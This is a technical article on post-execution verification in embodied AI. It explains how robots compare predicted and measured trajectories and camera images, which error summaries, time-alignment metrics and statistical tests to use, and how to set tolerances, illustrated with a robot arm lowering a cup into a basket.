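# Post-execution verification in embodied AI: comparing predicted and measured trajectories and setting tolerances

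## What is compared, and when

Post-execution verification means comparing the result of a machine's action with what its software predicted before the action began. It belongs to embodied AI, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program controls a body, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a drone. Physical actions miss their predicted results for ordinary reasons, such as an object slipping, a joint lagging or someone moving a basket. If the robot assumes the action worked anyway, it will base its next action on a false premise.

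The comparison needs four records:

- a prediction of the result, stored before the action begins;
- the action itself, meaning the commands that the robot received;
- a measurement of what happened, from sensors during or after the action;
- a rule that states how to compute the difference and how large a difference to accept.

If the software could revise its prediction while the arm moved, the prediction would drift towards the measurements and agree with them whatever happened. Without a record of the commands, nobody could tell a wrong prediction from a correct prediction of some other action. Someone who picks a limit after seeing the result can excuse any result. In their survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly require all verification to have evidence of what occurred and an "independently specified account of what should have occurred". The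 robot system in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) stores such records as separate events. After two actions, its history holds five states of the world: the observed starting state and, for each action, a predicted state and the reconciled state that the robot adopts for its next task.

Suppose a robot arm lowers a cup straight down into an open basket. The gripper travels 400 mm in 2 s, at a steady 0.2 m/s ignoring brief acceleration and braking. Sensors report its position 100 times a second, which gives 200 readings after the starting one, each 2 mm lower than the last. The cup clears the basket's rim by 25 mm on every side, so a sideways drift of 25 mm would bring it down on the rim. If the gripper then opens, the cup may fall to the floor.

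### States, controllers and policies

The *state* of the arm is the set of numbers that describe it at one instant: the angles of its joints, the position and orientation of the gripper, and sometimes the position of the cup. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states over time. In the cup example, the predicted trajectory is a list of 201 states that the software stored before the arm moved, and the measured trajectory is the matching list from the sensors. The measured trajectory is also an estimate, because encoders measure only the joint angles, and software computes the gripper's position from those angles and the lengths of the arm's segments. A bent segment therefore makes the computed position wrong even if every sensor works.

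A *controller* is the program that directly controls the motors. Many times a second, it compares the arm's position with the commanded position and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. The commands come from a *policy*, a rule that turns observations into actions. In many recent robots, the policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction ("put the cup in the basket") and returns robot commands. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers adapted these networks from models of images and text. Many VLA policies return a short sequence of commands at once, called an *action chunk*, which the robot executes before the policy runs again.

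A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the current observation, usually together with the planned commands. It may output future camera images, or compact numerical features that omit most of the visual detail. Chen and colleagues caution that a world model's strength is the range of questions it can help answer, and that this does not guarantee accuracy.

When a VLA policy returns only commands, the prediction to check the result against has to come from the commanded path, a simulation or a separate world model. Some newer networks, called world-action models, generate the commands and the expected images together.

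### From Shakey to the robot agents of 2026

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute faced this problem around 1970 with Shakey, a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, argued that a robot must monitor the success of its plan whenever its software cannot fully model the world. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX1, a program that did this monitoring. The planner, STRIPS, produced a sequence of actions and the facts that should hold before and after each one, such as "the robot is next to box B1". PLANEX1 then extracted from those facts the minimal set that the remaining steps relied on at each point in the plan.

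After each action, PLANEX1 searched those sets backwards from the end of the plan, looking for one it could prove from the robot's current model of the world. If the final set held, the task was complete. If an earlier set held, the robot carried out the action that followed it. If none held, STRIPS made a new plan. In a scenario Fikes worked through, the robot bumps into a box missing from its model and takes another route, skips a push because two boxes are already together, and replans when a door it assumed was open is shut.

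Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wrote that such monitoring is necessary because actions can fail to have their intended effects, sensor data can be inaccurate, and mechanical tolerances can introduce errors. They thought that making a whole new plan after every step would eliminate many of these problems but would be too inefficient.

All of this work compared statements that were either true or false. Over a decade later, Wilkins (1984), in *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE*, still assumed that new information reaches the monitor as such statements. Such a monitor doesn't register a cup being 20 mm off course as a deviation until the error changes some statement from true to false.

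The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, estimates a state from noisy readings. It repeatedly predicts the next reading and corrects its estimate using the difference between the predicted and actual readings, called the *innovation*. It also computes how large the innovation should typically be, so an unusually large one suggests that something is wrong. But the filter can miss slow drift because it predicts only one step ahead, from an estimate it has just corrected. Suppose it follows its readings closely and expects no sideways motion. If a cup drifts sideways by 25 mm over 200 readings, each reading differs from its prediction by only about 0.125 mm, which is small enough to pass for sensor noise. Comparing the readings with a trajectory stored before the movement would show the full 25 mm drift.

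The robot agents of 2026 still check statements about expected effects, but they also use images. In *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026), the system turns each expected effect into a question about the camera image. After the robot picks up a cup, for example, the system asks whether "holding(robot, cup)" is now true. If the answer is no, it corrects its record of the scene from the observation and plans again. *NovaPlan* (2026) gives a vision-language model three images: one from before the action, one from after it, and one of the expected outcome, taken from a generated video plan. The starting image lets the model distinguish an action that changed nothing from one that changed the wrong thing.

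### Neighbouring checks

Surveys sort checks on AI agents mainly by when they happen. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) divides them into pre-execution, runtime and post-hoc, and Qin and colleagues divide them into before, during and after. These labels are clear only when the step they refer to is named. For example, if a robot lowers a cup partway through a task, a comparison made at the end of the descent comes after that step but during the task.

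Before the robot moves, software can screen the planned path against a map of obstacles and reject it if it would hit one. This catches planning mistakes before they can cause damage, though the map may be outdated or wrong. In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) call checking before execution "fundamentally insufficient" for embodied systems, because the same action can end very differently after a small change in pose, contact or material. That is a good reason to check the result as well, but screening is still worth keeping because it can stop the robot from attempting a path that was never going to work.

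A command filter sits between the policy and the motors and blocks or alters any command that breaks a limit, such as a speed limit near a person. It can do this without a record of what the arm did next. Dantas and colleagues rate runtime monitoring, which includes such filters, as the most mature way to enforce safety on agents built on language models, but say its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

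A success test compares the final scene with the goal, for example by checking whether the cup is in the basket, and needs no predicted trajectory. The task can succeed despite a large divergence from the prediction, as when the cup clips the rim and still falls in. It can also fail when the arm follows its predicted path perfectly but the gripper is empty. Most published evaluations are success tests. Of the 64 benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined, only 5 explicitly scored predictions of what an action would cause, and only 3 explicitly scored the agent's own judgement of the outcome. A high success rate on the other benchmarks is weak evidence that a robot can predict the effects of its actions or judge their outcomes.

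An audit examines a log after the work is over, to explain a failure or settle who was responsible. It may use the same four records as post-execution verification, but its findings come too late to change the robot's next action. Chen and colleagues treat that timing as part of what verification means, so the verdict has to come while it can still alter the task.

### After one movement, before the next

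When the arm stops inside the basket, comparing its measured and predicted positions completes the descent and also determines whether the gripper may open, since opening it assumes that the cup is below the rim. Similarly, the agent in *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) issues a command to place an object only after a gripper-width sensor and a wrist-camera image have confirmed the grasp. The earlier PLANEX1 used a single search to check the last outcome and pick the next action.

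Other designs keep separate checks. *PLanAR* (2026) tests the required conditions before each action, the expected effects after it, and the goal after the whole sequence. Checking again before the next action makes sense when the scene can change between movements, because a position that was right when the arm stopped may no longer be right if someone has since nudged the basket.

The designer must also choose how often to compare the predicted and measured trajectories, and the cup example shows the effect of this choice. Suppose the cup drifts sideways at a steady rate and is 25 mm off after 1.4 s, when its base reaches the rim, 280 mm below the start. The tolerance is 10 mm, and the policy issues commands in chunks of 50, one command per sensor reading, so each chunk lasts 0.5 s.

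| When the system compares | When it finds more than 10 mm of drift | Where the cup is by then |
|---|---|---|
| At every reading | 0.57 s | 166 mm above the rim |
| At the end of each chunk | 1.0 s | 80 mm above the rim |
| At the end of the movement | 2.0 s | On the rim, after 0.6 s of pressing |
| At the end of the task | After the gripper has opened | Possibly on the floor |

At the end of the first chunk, the deviation is 8.9 mm and the check lets the arm continue. Checking after each chunk still stops the arm before contact, which a check at the end of the movement cannot do.

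Frequent comparison requires a predicted state for every reading, while a check at the end of the movement requires only one. It also makes a false alarm more likely. If each comparison had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, one comparison per movement would stop 0.1% of healthy descents, and 200 comparisons would stop about 18%. Neighbouring readings share much of their error, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still rise with the number of comparisons.

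*Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) compares predicted and live camera images while the robot is executing an action chunk. Before the robot moves, the model predicts several frames, each for a set step in the chunk. When the robot reaches one of those steps, the system compares the live image with the frame predicted for it. The alarm threshold is also fixed in advance.

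Judging a whole task takes a longer record than judging a single movement or skill. *Capek 0.5* (2026) describes a vision-language model trained on examples of both. For a movement or skill, the model receives a short window of images around the action; for a task, it receives the observations up to the current checkpoint. If the instruction was to rinse a cup and put it in a basket, a few images could show that the cup is in the basket but not that the robot rinsed it first.

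### Tracking error and prediction error

Engineers can compare the measured trajectory with two references. *Tracking error* is its distance from the commanded path. *Prediction error* is its distance from the path a model predicted the arm would take, given those commands. The two are easy to confuse because both are expressed in millimetres and use the same sensor readings.

Suppose the arm has a soft controller, which trails its commands by 0.1 s. At 0.2 m/s, the gripper is 20 mm above its commanded position for most of the descent. A model trained on earlier runs of this arm predicts a lag of 19 mm, so the prediction error is 1 mm while the tracking error is 20 mm. A 10 mm tolerance on tracking error would halt every descent, even though nothing is wrong with the arm. The same tolerance would not cause these halts if the system compared positions only at the end, after the gripper had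 caught up.

If a technician retunes the controller and the arm's lag shrinks to 1 mm, but nobody retrains the model, the model still predicts a lag of 19 mm. The tracking error falls to 1 mm, while the prediction error rises to 18 mm. The arm follows its commands better than before, and the large prediction error means that the model is out of date.

The measured path's error relative to the predicted path and its error relative to the commanded path, taken as vectors, differ by exactly the gap between the predicted and commanded paths. The software can compute that gap before the arm moves. If the gap is zero, the two errors are equal. This is the case in the simulated robot system of the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which executes the same path it previewed and compares positions after each movement.

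## Measuring divergence over time

The basic divergence error is a subtraction, repeated at each instant:

$$e(t) = x_{\text{measured}}(t) - x_{\text{predicted}}(t)$$

For the cup's position, $e(t)$ has three components in millimetres, two horizontal and one vertical. Its length, $\|e(t)\|$, is the straight-line distance between the cup's actual position and its position in the stored prediction. Replacing the predicted path with the commanded one gives the tracking error, and nearly everything below applies to that error too.

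### Position, orientation, speed and grip

Subtraction works for positions but not for orientations. A gripper turned to 359° is only 2° away from one turned to 1°, yet the difference between the numbers is 358°. Software therefore looks for the single rotation that would turn the predicted orientation into the measured one, and uses the angle of that rotation as the error. If the matrices $R_m$ and $R_p$ encode the measured and predicted orientations, the angle is

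$$\theta = \arccos\left(\frac{\operatorname{trace}(R_m R_p^\top) - 1}{2}\right)$$

Lee and Civera (2022), in *What's Wrong with the Absolute Trajectory Error?*, use this angle to compare camera orientations.

Speed errors are noisier than position errors. If each position reading has a random error of about 0.5 mm, a speed computed from two readings 10 ms apart has a random error of about 70 mm/s, over a third of the arm's actual speed. Using readings 100 ms apart cuts that to 7 mm/s but blurs any event shorter than 100 ms. Speed is still worth checking because it shows a blocked movement earlier. When the cup lands on the rim, the speed error immediately jumps to 200 mm/s, while the position error takes another 50 ms to reach 10 mm.

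The gripper's opening is also a length, but a 5 mm difference in opening isn't equivalent to a 5 mm difference in height, because it may mean that the gripper has dropped the cup.

An engineer who wants one number for position and orientation has to convert radians into millimetres:

$$E = \sqrt{\|e_{\text{position}}\|^2 + (\ell\,\theta)^2}$$

The length $\ell$ sets how much a rotation counts. A sensible choice is the distance from the grip to the part of the object that could hit something. If the base of the cup hangs 100 mm below the fingers, a tilt of 0.15 rad moves the base about 15 mm sideways.

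The *Auriga Technical Report* checks position, orientation and gripper opening separately, with default tolerances of 10 mm for position and 0.15 rad for orientation. Separate checks make it easier to see what went wrong, but they can miss errors that are each within tolerance and together cause a failure. In the cup example, a gripper that is 10 mm off to one side and tilted by 0.15 rad in the same direction passes both checks, but the base of the cup is 25 mm off and on the rim. Computing the position of the base would reveal this.

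Limits on individual joints are even harder to relate to the task. The *joint_trajectory_controller* in the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS) accepts tolerances on the position, velocity and acceleration of each joint. Its sample configuration allows a joint to stray by 0.05 rad along the path. That much rotation moves the gripper 40 mm if the joint is a shoulder 800 mm away, and 5 mm if it is a wrist 100 mm away. An engineer who enters a tolerance of 0 to demand perfect tracking may switch the check off. The controller treats a requested 0 as "use the default", and in an older release of ROS the default for each joint is also 0, which means no check.

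Some learned systems rescale every dimension to a common range and then compute the ordinary distance. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) does this and adds no further weights. Rescaling itself weights the errors, however. If the software divides each error by the usual range of motion in that direction, a 1 mm error counts for more in directions where the robot rarely moves far.

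### Summarising a whole movement

The 200 readings of the descent give 200 values of $\|e\|$, and a tolerance usually applies to one number. Four common summaries are:

$$E_{\text{end}} = \|e_N\| \qquad E_{\text{peak}} = \max_k \|e_k\|$$

$$E_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\|e_k\|^2} \qquad E_{\text{acc}} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\|e_k\|\,\Delta t$$

Here $N$ is the number of readings and $\Delta t$ the time between them. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is a kind of average in which large errors count for more. The accumulated error is the area under the error curve, in millimetre-seconds. Suppose an external camera tracks the cup 100 times a second, and every error apart from the fault is zero:

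| Fault during the descent | Endpoint | Peak | RMS | Accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knock holds the cup 30 mm aside for 0.1 s, then it swings back | 0 mm | 30 mm | 6.7 mm | 3 mm·s |
| The robot's base stands 8 mm from its assumed place | 8 mm | 8 mm | 8 mm | 16 mm·s |
| The cup slips 12 mm for the last 0.1 s | 12 mm | 12 mm | 2.7 mm | 1.2 mm·s |
| The camera returns one false reading, 40 mm off | 0 mm | 40 mm | 2.8 mm | 0.4 mm·s |

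Endpoint error detects the slip but misses the knock, which was over before the arm stopped. Peak error detects the knock but ignores duration, so a base that is 8 mm off for the whole descent scores the same as a wobble that reaches 8 mm once. It also reacts most strongly to the false reading. RMS error reveals the misplaced base if healthy runs usually score 2 mm, but it averages the late slip down to 2.7 mm. Accumulated error separates the misplaced base from the rest by a wide margin but barely registers the slip. It also grows with the duration of the movement, so a limit set for a 2 s descent doesn't suit a 10 s one. If the software adds up signed errors instead of distances, a vibration of 5 mm to either side adds almost nothing to the total.

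For the cup, peak error is the natural choice during the descent, and endpoint error is the natural choice just before the gripper opens. RMS error is more useful for comparing many runs than for deciding when to stop one.

A few large errors can also make RMS error insensitive to changes in the rest. With the knock from the table and the other 190 readings off by 1 mm instead of perfect, the RMS is 6.8 mm. Doubling that ordinary error to 2 mm raises it only to 7.0 mm. Lee and Civera found the same problem in simulations of camera paths, where a few extreme values hid the differences among the rest. Their replacement metric caps each distance before averaging, which is reasonable for ranking algorithms, but in a monitor it would hide the events the monitor is meant to detect. *Dream.exe* (2026), which runs motions extracted from generated videos on a simulated robot, reports the 95th percentile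 of position and rotation error separately. This ignores the worst 5% of readings, here 10 out of 200, so it discards the false camera reading but also any knock shorter than 0.1 s.

Published RMS figures also need care, because aligning the paths before measuring the distance between them can hide errors. In research on localisation, where a robot estimates its own path, the usual score is the *absolute trajectory error*. *The TUM VI Benchmark for Evaluating Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2018) computes it by shifting and rotating one path to best fit the other, then taking the RMS distance. This is harmless in localisation because the estimated path's starting point is arbitrary. For the arm with the misplaced base, however, the fit would remove the 8 mm offset and give an error of zero. Some versions also rescale the path. Lee and Civera describe a camera on one end of a rod that swings in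 a circle around tracking markers at the other end. If the evaluator mistakes the markers' fixed position for the camera's, the best fit shrinks the whole circle to a point, which also gives an error of zero.

*Relative* error compares changes over short stretches instead of positions. It helps when one early mistake affects everything after it. A wheeled robot that turns 1° too far at the start of a straight 10 m drive ends up 175 mm off, but only 17 mm off if it makes the same mistake one metre before the end. *Debiasing 6-DOF IMU via Hierarchical Learning of Continuous Bias Dynamics* (2025) therefore cuts the two paths into pieces of equal length and compares the change of pose over each piece. However, slow drift nearly disappears over short stretches. A cup that drifts 25 mm in 1.4 s moves less than 2 mm in any tenth of a second.

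### Delays and time alignment

All these formulas compare readings taken at the same time. An arm that follows its predicted path perfectly but 50 ms late is therefore 10 mm behind throughout the descent, which uses up the whole 10 mm tolerance.

The apparent delay may be a timestamp error. If the camera takes 50 ms to deliver an image and the software stamps it with the time of arrival, the measured trajectory will lag by 50 ms even when the arm is on time. Correcting the timestamps fixes this. For real delays, it is often enough to split the error into components along and across the path. The late cup is 10 mm off along the path and 0 mm across it, and only an error across the path could make it land on the rim.

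If the delay is constant, the software can shift one record by that amount and subtract as before. Delays that vary during the movement need a method that can stretch and compress time.

*Dynamic time warping* pairs the readings of two sequences so that the sum of the distances between partners is as small as possible. A reading may have several partners, but the pairing may never go backwards. *A Vision-Based Framework for Manual Assembly Verification and Adaptive Operator Assistance* (2026) uses it to compare a worker's hand movement with an expert's, since the two rarely take equally long. The program fills in a table, in which $d(i,j)$ is the distance between reading $i$ of one sequence and reading $j$ of the other:

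$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

Suppose an arm is predicted to travel 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm by successive readings, and the measured distances are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 6 mm. Subtracting reading by reading gives errors of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2 mm, a sum of 8 mm. Time warping pairs both measured zeros with the predicted zero, then 2 with 2, 4 with 4 and 6 with 6. The predicted 8 must also be paired with the measured 6, so the total error is 2 mm, the distance the arm has not yet covered.

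The *Fréchet distance* uses the largest gap between the paths, whereas time warping sums the gaps. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, each free to slow down or stop but not to turn back, the distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both finish. Much as with peak error, a 30 mm knock gives a Fréchet distance of 30 mm however briefly it lasts.

Neither measure penalizes differences in timing. If the cup catches on the rim for ten seconds and then slides in, time warping pairs all thousand readings from the rim with the one predicted reading at that height, which adds almost nothing to the total distance. Engineers often prevent this by limiting how far apart in time two paired readings can be.

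Conformance testing checks whether a system behaves like its model when both receive the same inputs, and some of its definitions include such a limit. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues, 2014) calls two trajectories $(\tau,\varepsilon)$-close if every reading of either one has a counterpart in the other less than $\tau$ away in time and less than $\varepsilon$ away in value. It uses two parameters because a single one is too restrictive when time and output have different orders of magnitude. The late but accurate descent is close for $\tau$ = 60 ms and $\varepsilon$ = 1 mm, provided the recording continues until the arm arrives. With $\tau$ barely above 20 ms, the nearest permitted counterpart is still 30 ms off, so $\varepsilon$ has to exceed 6 mm. The same trajectory can therefore pass or fail depending on how the designer splits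 the tolerance between time and space.

This definition matches each reading independently, so it can miss errors in the order of events. For example, a gripper might be supposed to move a part 5 mm left and then 5 mm right within 0.2 s to seat it, but instead move it right first and then left. Every predicted position still occurs in the measured trajectory about 0.1 s earlier or later, so with $\tau$ slightly above 0.1 s the two trajectories count as almost identical.

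The *Skorokhod metric* closes the gap by allowing only one continuous retiming $r$ of the whole trajectory, which may stretch and compress time but must keep the order. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, define the distance between trajectories $x$ and $y$ as the smallest achievable value, over all such retimings, of

$$\max\left(\sup_t |r(t)-t|,\;\; \sup_t \|x(r(t))-y(t)\|\right)$$

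The expression takes the larger of the greatest time shift and the greatest remaining gap in value ("sup" means the largest value over the movement). Because it compares a time with a length, the designer must decide how many milliseconds count as 1 mm. If 10 ms counts as 1 mm, the best retiming for the late descent shifts it by 33 ms, which counts as 3.3 mm, and leaves a gap of 3.3 mm. The distance is therefore 3.3 mm, compared with 10 mm from plain subtraction. No retiming can match the reversed wiggle to better than 5 mm.

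The metric suits sudden changes particularly well. *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) gives the example of two identical steps from 0 to 1 that happen at slightly different times. Their greatest difference is 1, however short the delay. Similarly, if a cup moving at 200 mm/s touches the basket's floor 10 ms late, the speed error is the full 200 mm/s for those 10 ms, even though the motion doesn't differ in any important way.

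Deshmukh and colleagues also proved that when two trajectories are close under this metric, properties of one hold for the other in a weakened form. If the predicted cup stays 25 mm from the rim and the retimed gap never exceeds 3 mm, the measured cup stays at least 22 mm away. Deadlines likewise loosen by the time shift. Their algorithm can process readings as they arrive if it matches them only within a fixed window, so the metric can be used during a movement. The windowed result can overstate the true distance but never understate it.

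Whether a delay is acceptable depends on what else is moving. If the robot is placing an object in a basket on a table, a 50 ms delay makes no difference as long as the gripper opens on arrival and not on a timer. If the basket is on a conveyor running at 0.3 m/s, it moves 15 mm in that time. When two arms carry a tray at 0.2 m/s and one lags by 50 ms, their grippers end up 10 mm out of position relative to each other and strain the tray, even though each arm follows its own path exactly. A person may also walk into a space that the arm was predicted to have left already. For such tasks the aligned distance is unsafe on its own, so the system should report the delay as a second number with its own limit, much as ROS has a setting for how late a movement may finish, separate from its path and goal tolerances.

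### Dividing by the expected error

A 6 mm error may be routine in one direction and alarming in another. Suppose the cup's vertical position normally has a standard deviation of 4 mm, because the arm's lag varies, while its position along each horizontal axis has a standard deviation of only 1 mm. A 6 mm error passes the 10 mm tolerance in any direction, but it is 1.5 standard deviations if it is vertical and six if it is along a horizontal axis.

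The *normalised innovation squared* (NIS) takes this into account. It combines two things that a Kalman filter already computes, the innovation $z$ (reading minus prediction) and a matrix $S$ that describes how much the innovation should vary:

$$\text{NIS} = z^\top S^{-1} z$$

When errors in the different directions vary independently, this means dividing each error by its standard deviation, squaring the results and adding them. The vertical error contributes $(6/4)^2 = 2.25$ and the sideways error contributes $(6/1)^2 = 36$.

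If the errors are normally distributed around zero and $S$ is correct, the NIS follows a chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. For three measured quantities, the table in LibreTexts' *A.3* gives limits of 7.815, 11.345 and 16.266, which healthy readings exceed 5%, 1% and 0.1% of the time. The vertical error is unremarkable, but the sideways error far exceeds the strictest limit. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) points out that the calculation doesn't require knowing the true state, so a robot can run it outside the laboratory.

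The score depends on $S$, however. Doubling all the standard deviations cuts the sideways score from 36 to 9, which is below even the 1% limit. A check on past data can reveal whether $S$ is inaccurate. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average NIS by the number of measured quantities, which should give a value near 1. A higher value means that the filter underestimates its errors or has a bias, and a lower one means that it overestimates them.

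Even the NIS check can mislead if the filter discards outliers, as many do. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the remaining readings no longer follow the usual chi-square distribution. If a perfectly tuned filter measures three quantities and discards the 5% of readings with the highest NIS, the rest average about 2.6 instead of 3. The filter then looks too cautious, and an engineer might wrongly shrink $S$. Computing the average NIS before discarding any readings avoids this problem.

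Averaging over several readings makes the test more sensitive. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) uses the rule that the sum of the scores from $K$ readings of $m$ quantities follows a chi-square distribution with $Km$ degrees of freedom. For ten readings of three quantities, the 5% limit is 43.8. A single score of 5 is ordinary, but ten scores that average 5 add up to 50, which exceeds the limit.

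The same scaling works for a trajectory stored before the movement, but the expected error has to grow with time because a prediction for the end of the descent is less certain than one for its start. A 6 mm sideways error is unusual after 0.1 s if the standard deviation is 1 mm, but not after 2 s if it has grown to 4 mm. The rule for sums no longer applies, because it requires independent errors, and a cup that is 5 mm off at one reading will be about 5 mm off at the next.

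### Adding up small deviations

An error that is too small to notice in one run may still matter if it keeps coming back. Quality engineers in factories look for such shifts with the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, recommends mainly for gradual changes. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the formulas, in which $y_i$ is the deviation from the normal mean, divided by the normal standard deviation:

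$$C_i^+ = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^+ + y_i - k) \qquad C_i^- = \max(0,\; C_{i-1}^- - y_i - k)$$

One sum accumulates positive deviations and the other negative ones. Each step subtracts an allowance $k$, usually half the shift the engineer wants to detect, from both sums, but neither can fall below zero. Either sum triggers an alarm when it exceeds a limit $h$.

Suppose the sideways endpoint error of a healthy descent averages zero with a standard deviation of 1 mm. Then a camera mount works loose and shifts the average by 1 mm. With $k$ = 0.5 and $h$ = 4, eight descents might look like this:

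| Descent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint error (mm) | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $C^+$ | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.2 |

The eighth descent triggers the alarm although no single error exceeded 1.6 mm. Healthy errors of 0.8, −0.3, 0.6 and −1.1 mm would give sums of 0.3, 0, 0.1 and 0.

With these settings and independent, normally distributed errors, a false alarm occurs about once in 168 healthy values. That is tolerable with one value per descent. At 100 readings a second, it would mean a false alarm roughly every 1.7 s, more than one per descent, and the similarity of neighbouring readings would make false alarms even more frequent. Within a movement, the error from the stored trajectory is usually the better guide to drift.

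### How fast the error can grow

How far could a healthy run stray from a good prediction? Suppose the predicted state follows the equation $\dot{\hat{x}} = f(\hat{x},u)$, where $u$ stands for the commands and the dot for the rate of change. The real arm follows the same equation plus a disturbance $w$, such as friction or an imperfect model, whose size never exceeds $d$. Suppose also that $f$ is smooth enough for two nearby states to have nearby rates of change:

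$$\|f(x,u) - f(\hat{x},u)\| \le L\,\|x - \hat{x}\|$$

The constant $L$ is the sensitivity of the dynamics. If $L$ is 1 per second, two copies of the arm that are 1 mm apart separate at no more than 1 mm/s. The error therefore grows at a rate of at most

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|e\| \le L\|e\| + d$$

(on the left, $d/dt$ is the derivative; on the right, $d$ is the bound on the disturbance). Multiplying by $\exp(-Lt)$ and collecting the terms with $\|e\|$ on the left gives

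$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\|e\|\exp(-Lt)\right) \le d\,\exp(-Lt)$$

Integrating from 0 to $t$, with an initial error of $e_0$, and multiplying by $\exp(Lt)$ produces the bound:

$$\|e(t)\| \le e_0\exp(Lt) + \frac{d}{L}\left(\exp(Lt)-1\right)$$

With $e_0$ = 1 mm, $L$ = 1 per second and $d$ = 2 mm/s, the bound is 3 mm after 0.5 s and 10 mm when the cup reaches the rim at 1.4 s. At the end of the descent, after 2 s, it is $7.4 + 12.8 \approx 20$ mm. If the movement took 4 s, the bound would be 162 mm. This worst-case bound is often very loose, because a controller that keeps correcting the arm's position reduces errors that the bound assumes will grow. But the controller can correct only what it measures, so an error from a bent segment or a misplaced base remains. Methods that compute *reachable sets*, which contain every state the robot could be in, give tighter bounds ("Certifying a tolerance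 by proof").

Contact breaks the assumption of smoothness. A cup that is 24.9 mm off to one side passes the rim and keeps descending at 200 mm/s. One that is 25.1 mm off lands on the rim and stops. A 0.2 mm difference in position changes the speed by 200 mm/s, so $L$ must be at least 1,000 per second. Two cups closer together on either side of the edge would require a larger $L$, and for perfectly rigid objects no finite $L$ is enough. Even with $L$ at 1,000 per second, the bound multiplies the initial error by about 22,000 within 10 ms, which makes it useless.

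The bound is more useful for the stretches between contacts. Abbas and colleagues handle sudden changes by counting them and comparing only readings with the same count. If the prediction contains one contact, with the floor of the basket, and the arm registers another at the rim, the readings after the first contact no longer have valid matches, so the comparison correctly fails. This requires a sensor that detects contacts. Where contact is expected but its exact moment is uncertain, a rule from the same work allows the two records to differ on whether there is contact, but only for a set time.

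Between contacts, restarting the prediction from a fresh measurement keeps the bound small. Many mobile robots already plan this way. In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design* (Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues, 2020), a two-wheeled Segway planned a new trajectory every 0.5 s and a small car-like rover every 0.375 s. If the arm's prediction restarts every 0.5 s with an initial error of 1 mm, the bound never exceeds 3 mm.

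The best interval depends on how quickly predictions become inaccurate. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* estimates this by generating versions of an action chunk from slightly different random noise and measuring how far they spread apart at each step. Once the spread passes a limit, the robot stops executing the chunk and plans again. The spread measures the policy's instability, but it can't replace a comparison with sensor data, because a policy that makes the same mistake from every starting noise shows no spread.

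Restarting the prediction can hide slow drift, as the Kalman filter's one-step predictions can. If every new prediction starts from the drifting cup's current position and continues straight down, the error grows to 8.9 mm within half a second and then resets to zero. It never reaches the 10 mm tolerance, yet the cup still lands on the rim. The drift would not stay hidden if each new plan aimed at the centre of the basket, because the arm would then steer back. Otherwise, the system has to keep the original trajectory as a second reference or add up the error vectors from each restart. At the rim, errors of 8.9, 8.9 and 7.1 mm in the same direction add up to 25 mm.

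## Comparing predicted and observed camera images

The measures in the previous section need coordinates, but many learned policies take in camera images instead, and the world models that accompany them predict future images or features. This is largely because the training videos don't come with coordinates. A video of someone putting a cup in a basket shows where the cup goes, but adding its coordinates would take a tracking system or a person to label every frame. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes V-JEPA 2, a model that learned first from internet video with no record of actions, and then from a much smaller amount of robot video. Some things also lack convenient coordinates. There is no standard way to write down the state of a crumpled towel, but a camera can photograph it.

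Early systems predicted pixels. Deep Visual Foresight used these predictions to choose a robot's actions. PlaNet later planned with a compact internal state instead, so it did not have to generate every future frame. Using such learned features takes less computation, but a tolerance on them is hard to interpret because a feature distance of 0.3 does not correspond to a known clearance from, say, the rim of a basket.

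### Why image differences mislead

The simplest check subtracts the observed image from the predicted one, pixel by pixel, and averages the squared differences. Suppose the image is 200 by 200 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. If a cloud moves away from the sun and every pixel brightens by 10 levels, the mean squared error is 100. If instead the cup slips out of the gripper and out of view, and the 400 pixels it should have covered each differ from the prediction by 80 levels, the mean squared error is $400 \times 80^2 / 40{,}000 = 64$. The change in sunlight produces a larger error than the lost cup, so any threshold low enough to catch the lost cup would also stop the robot when the sunlight changes this much. Predicted images add their own errors, such as a blurred edge or a misdrawn handle.

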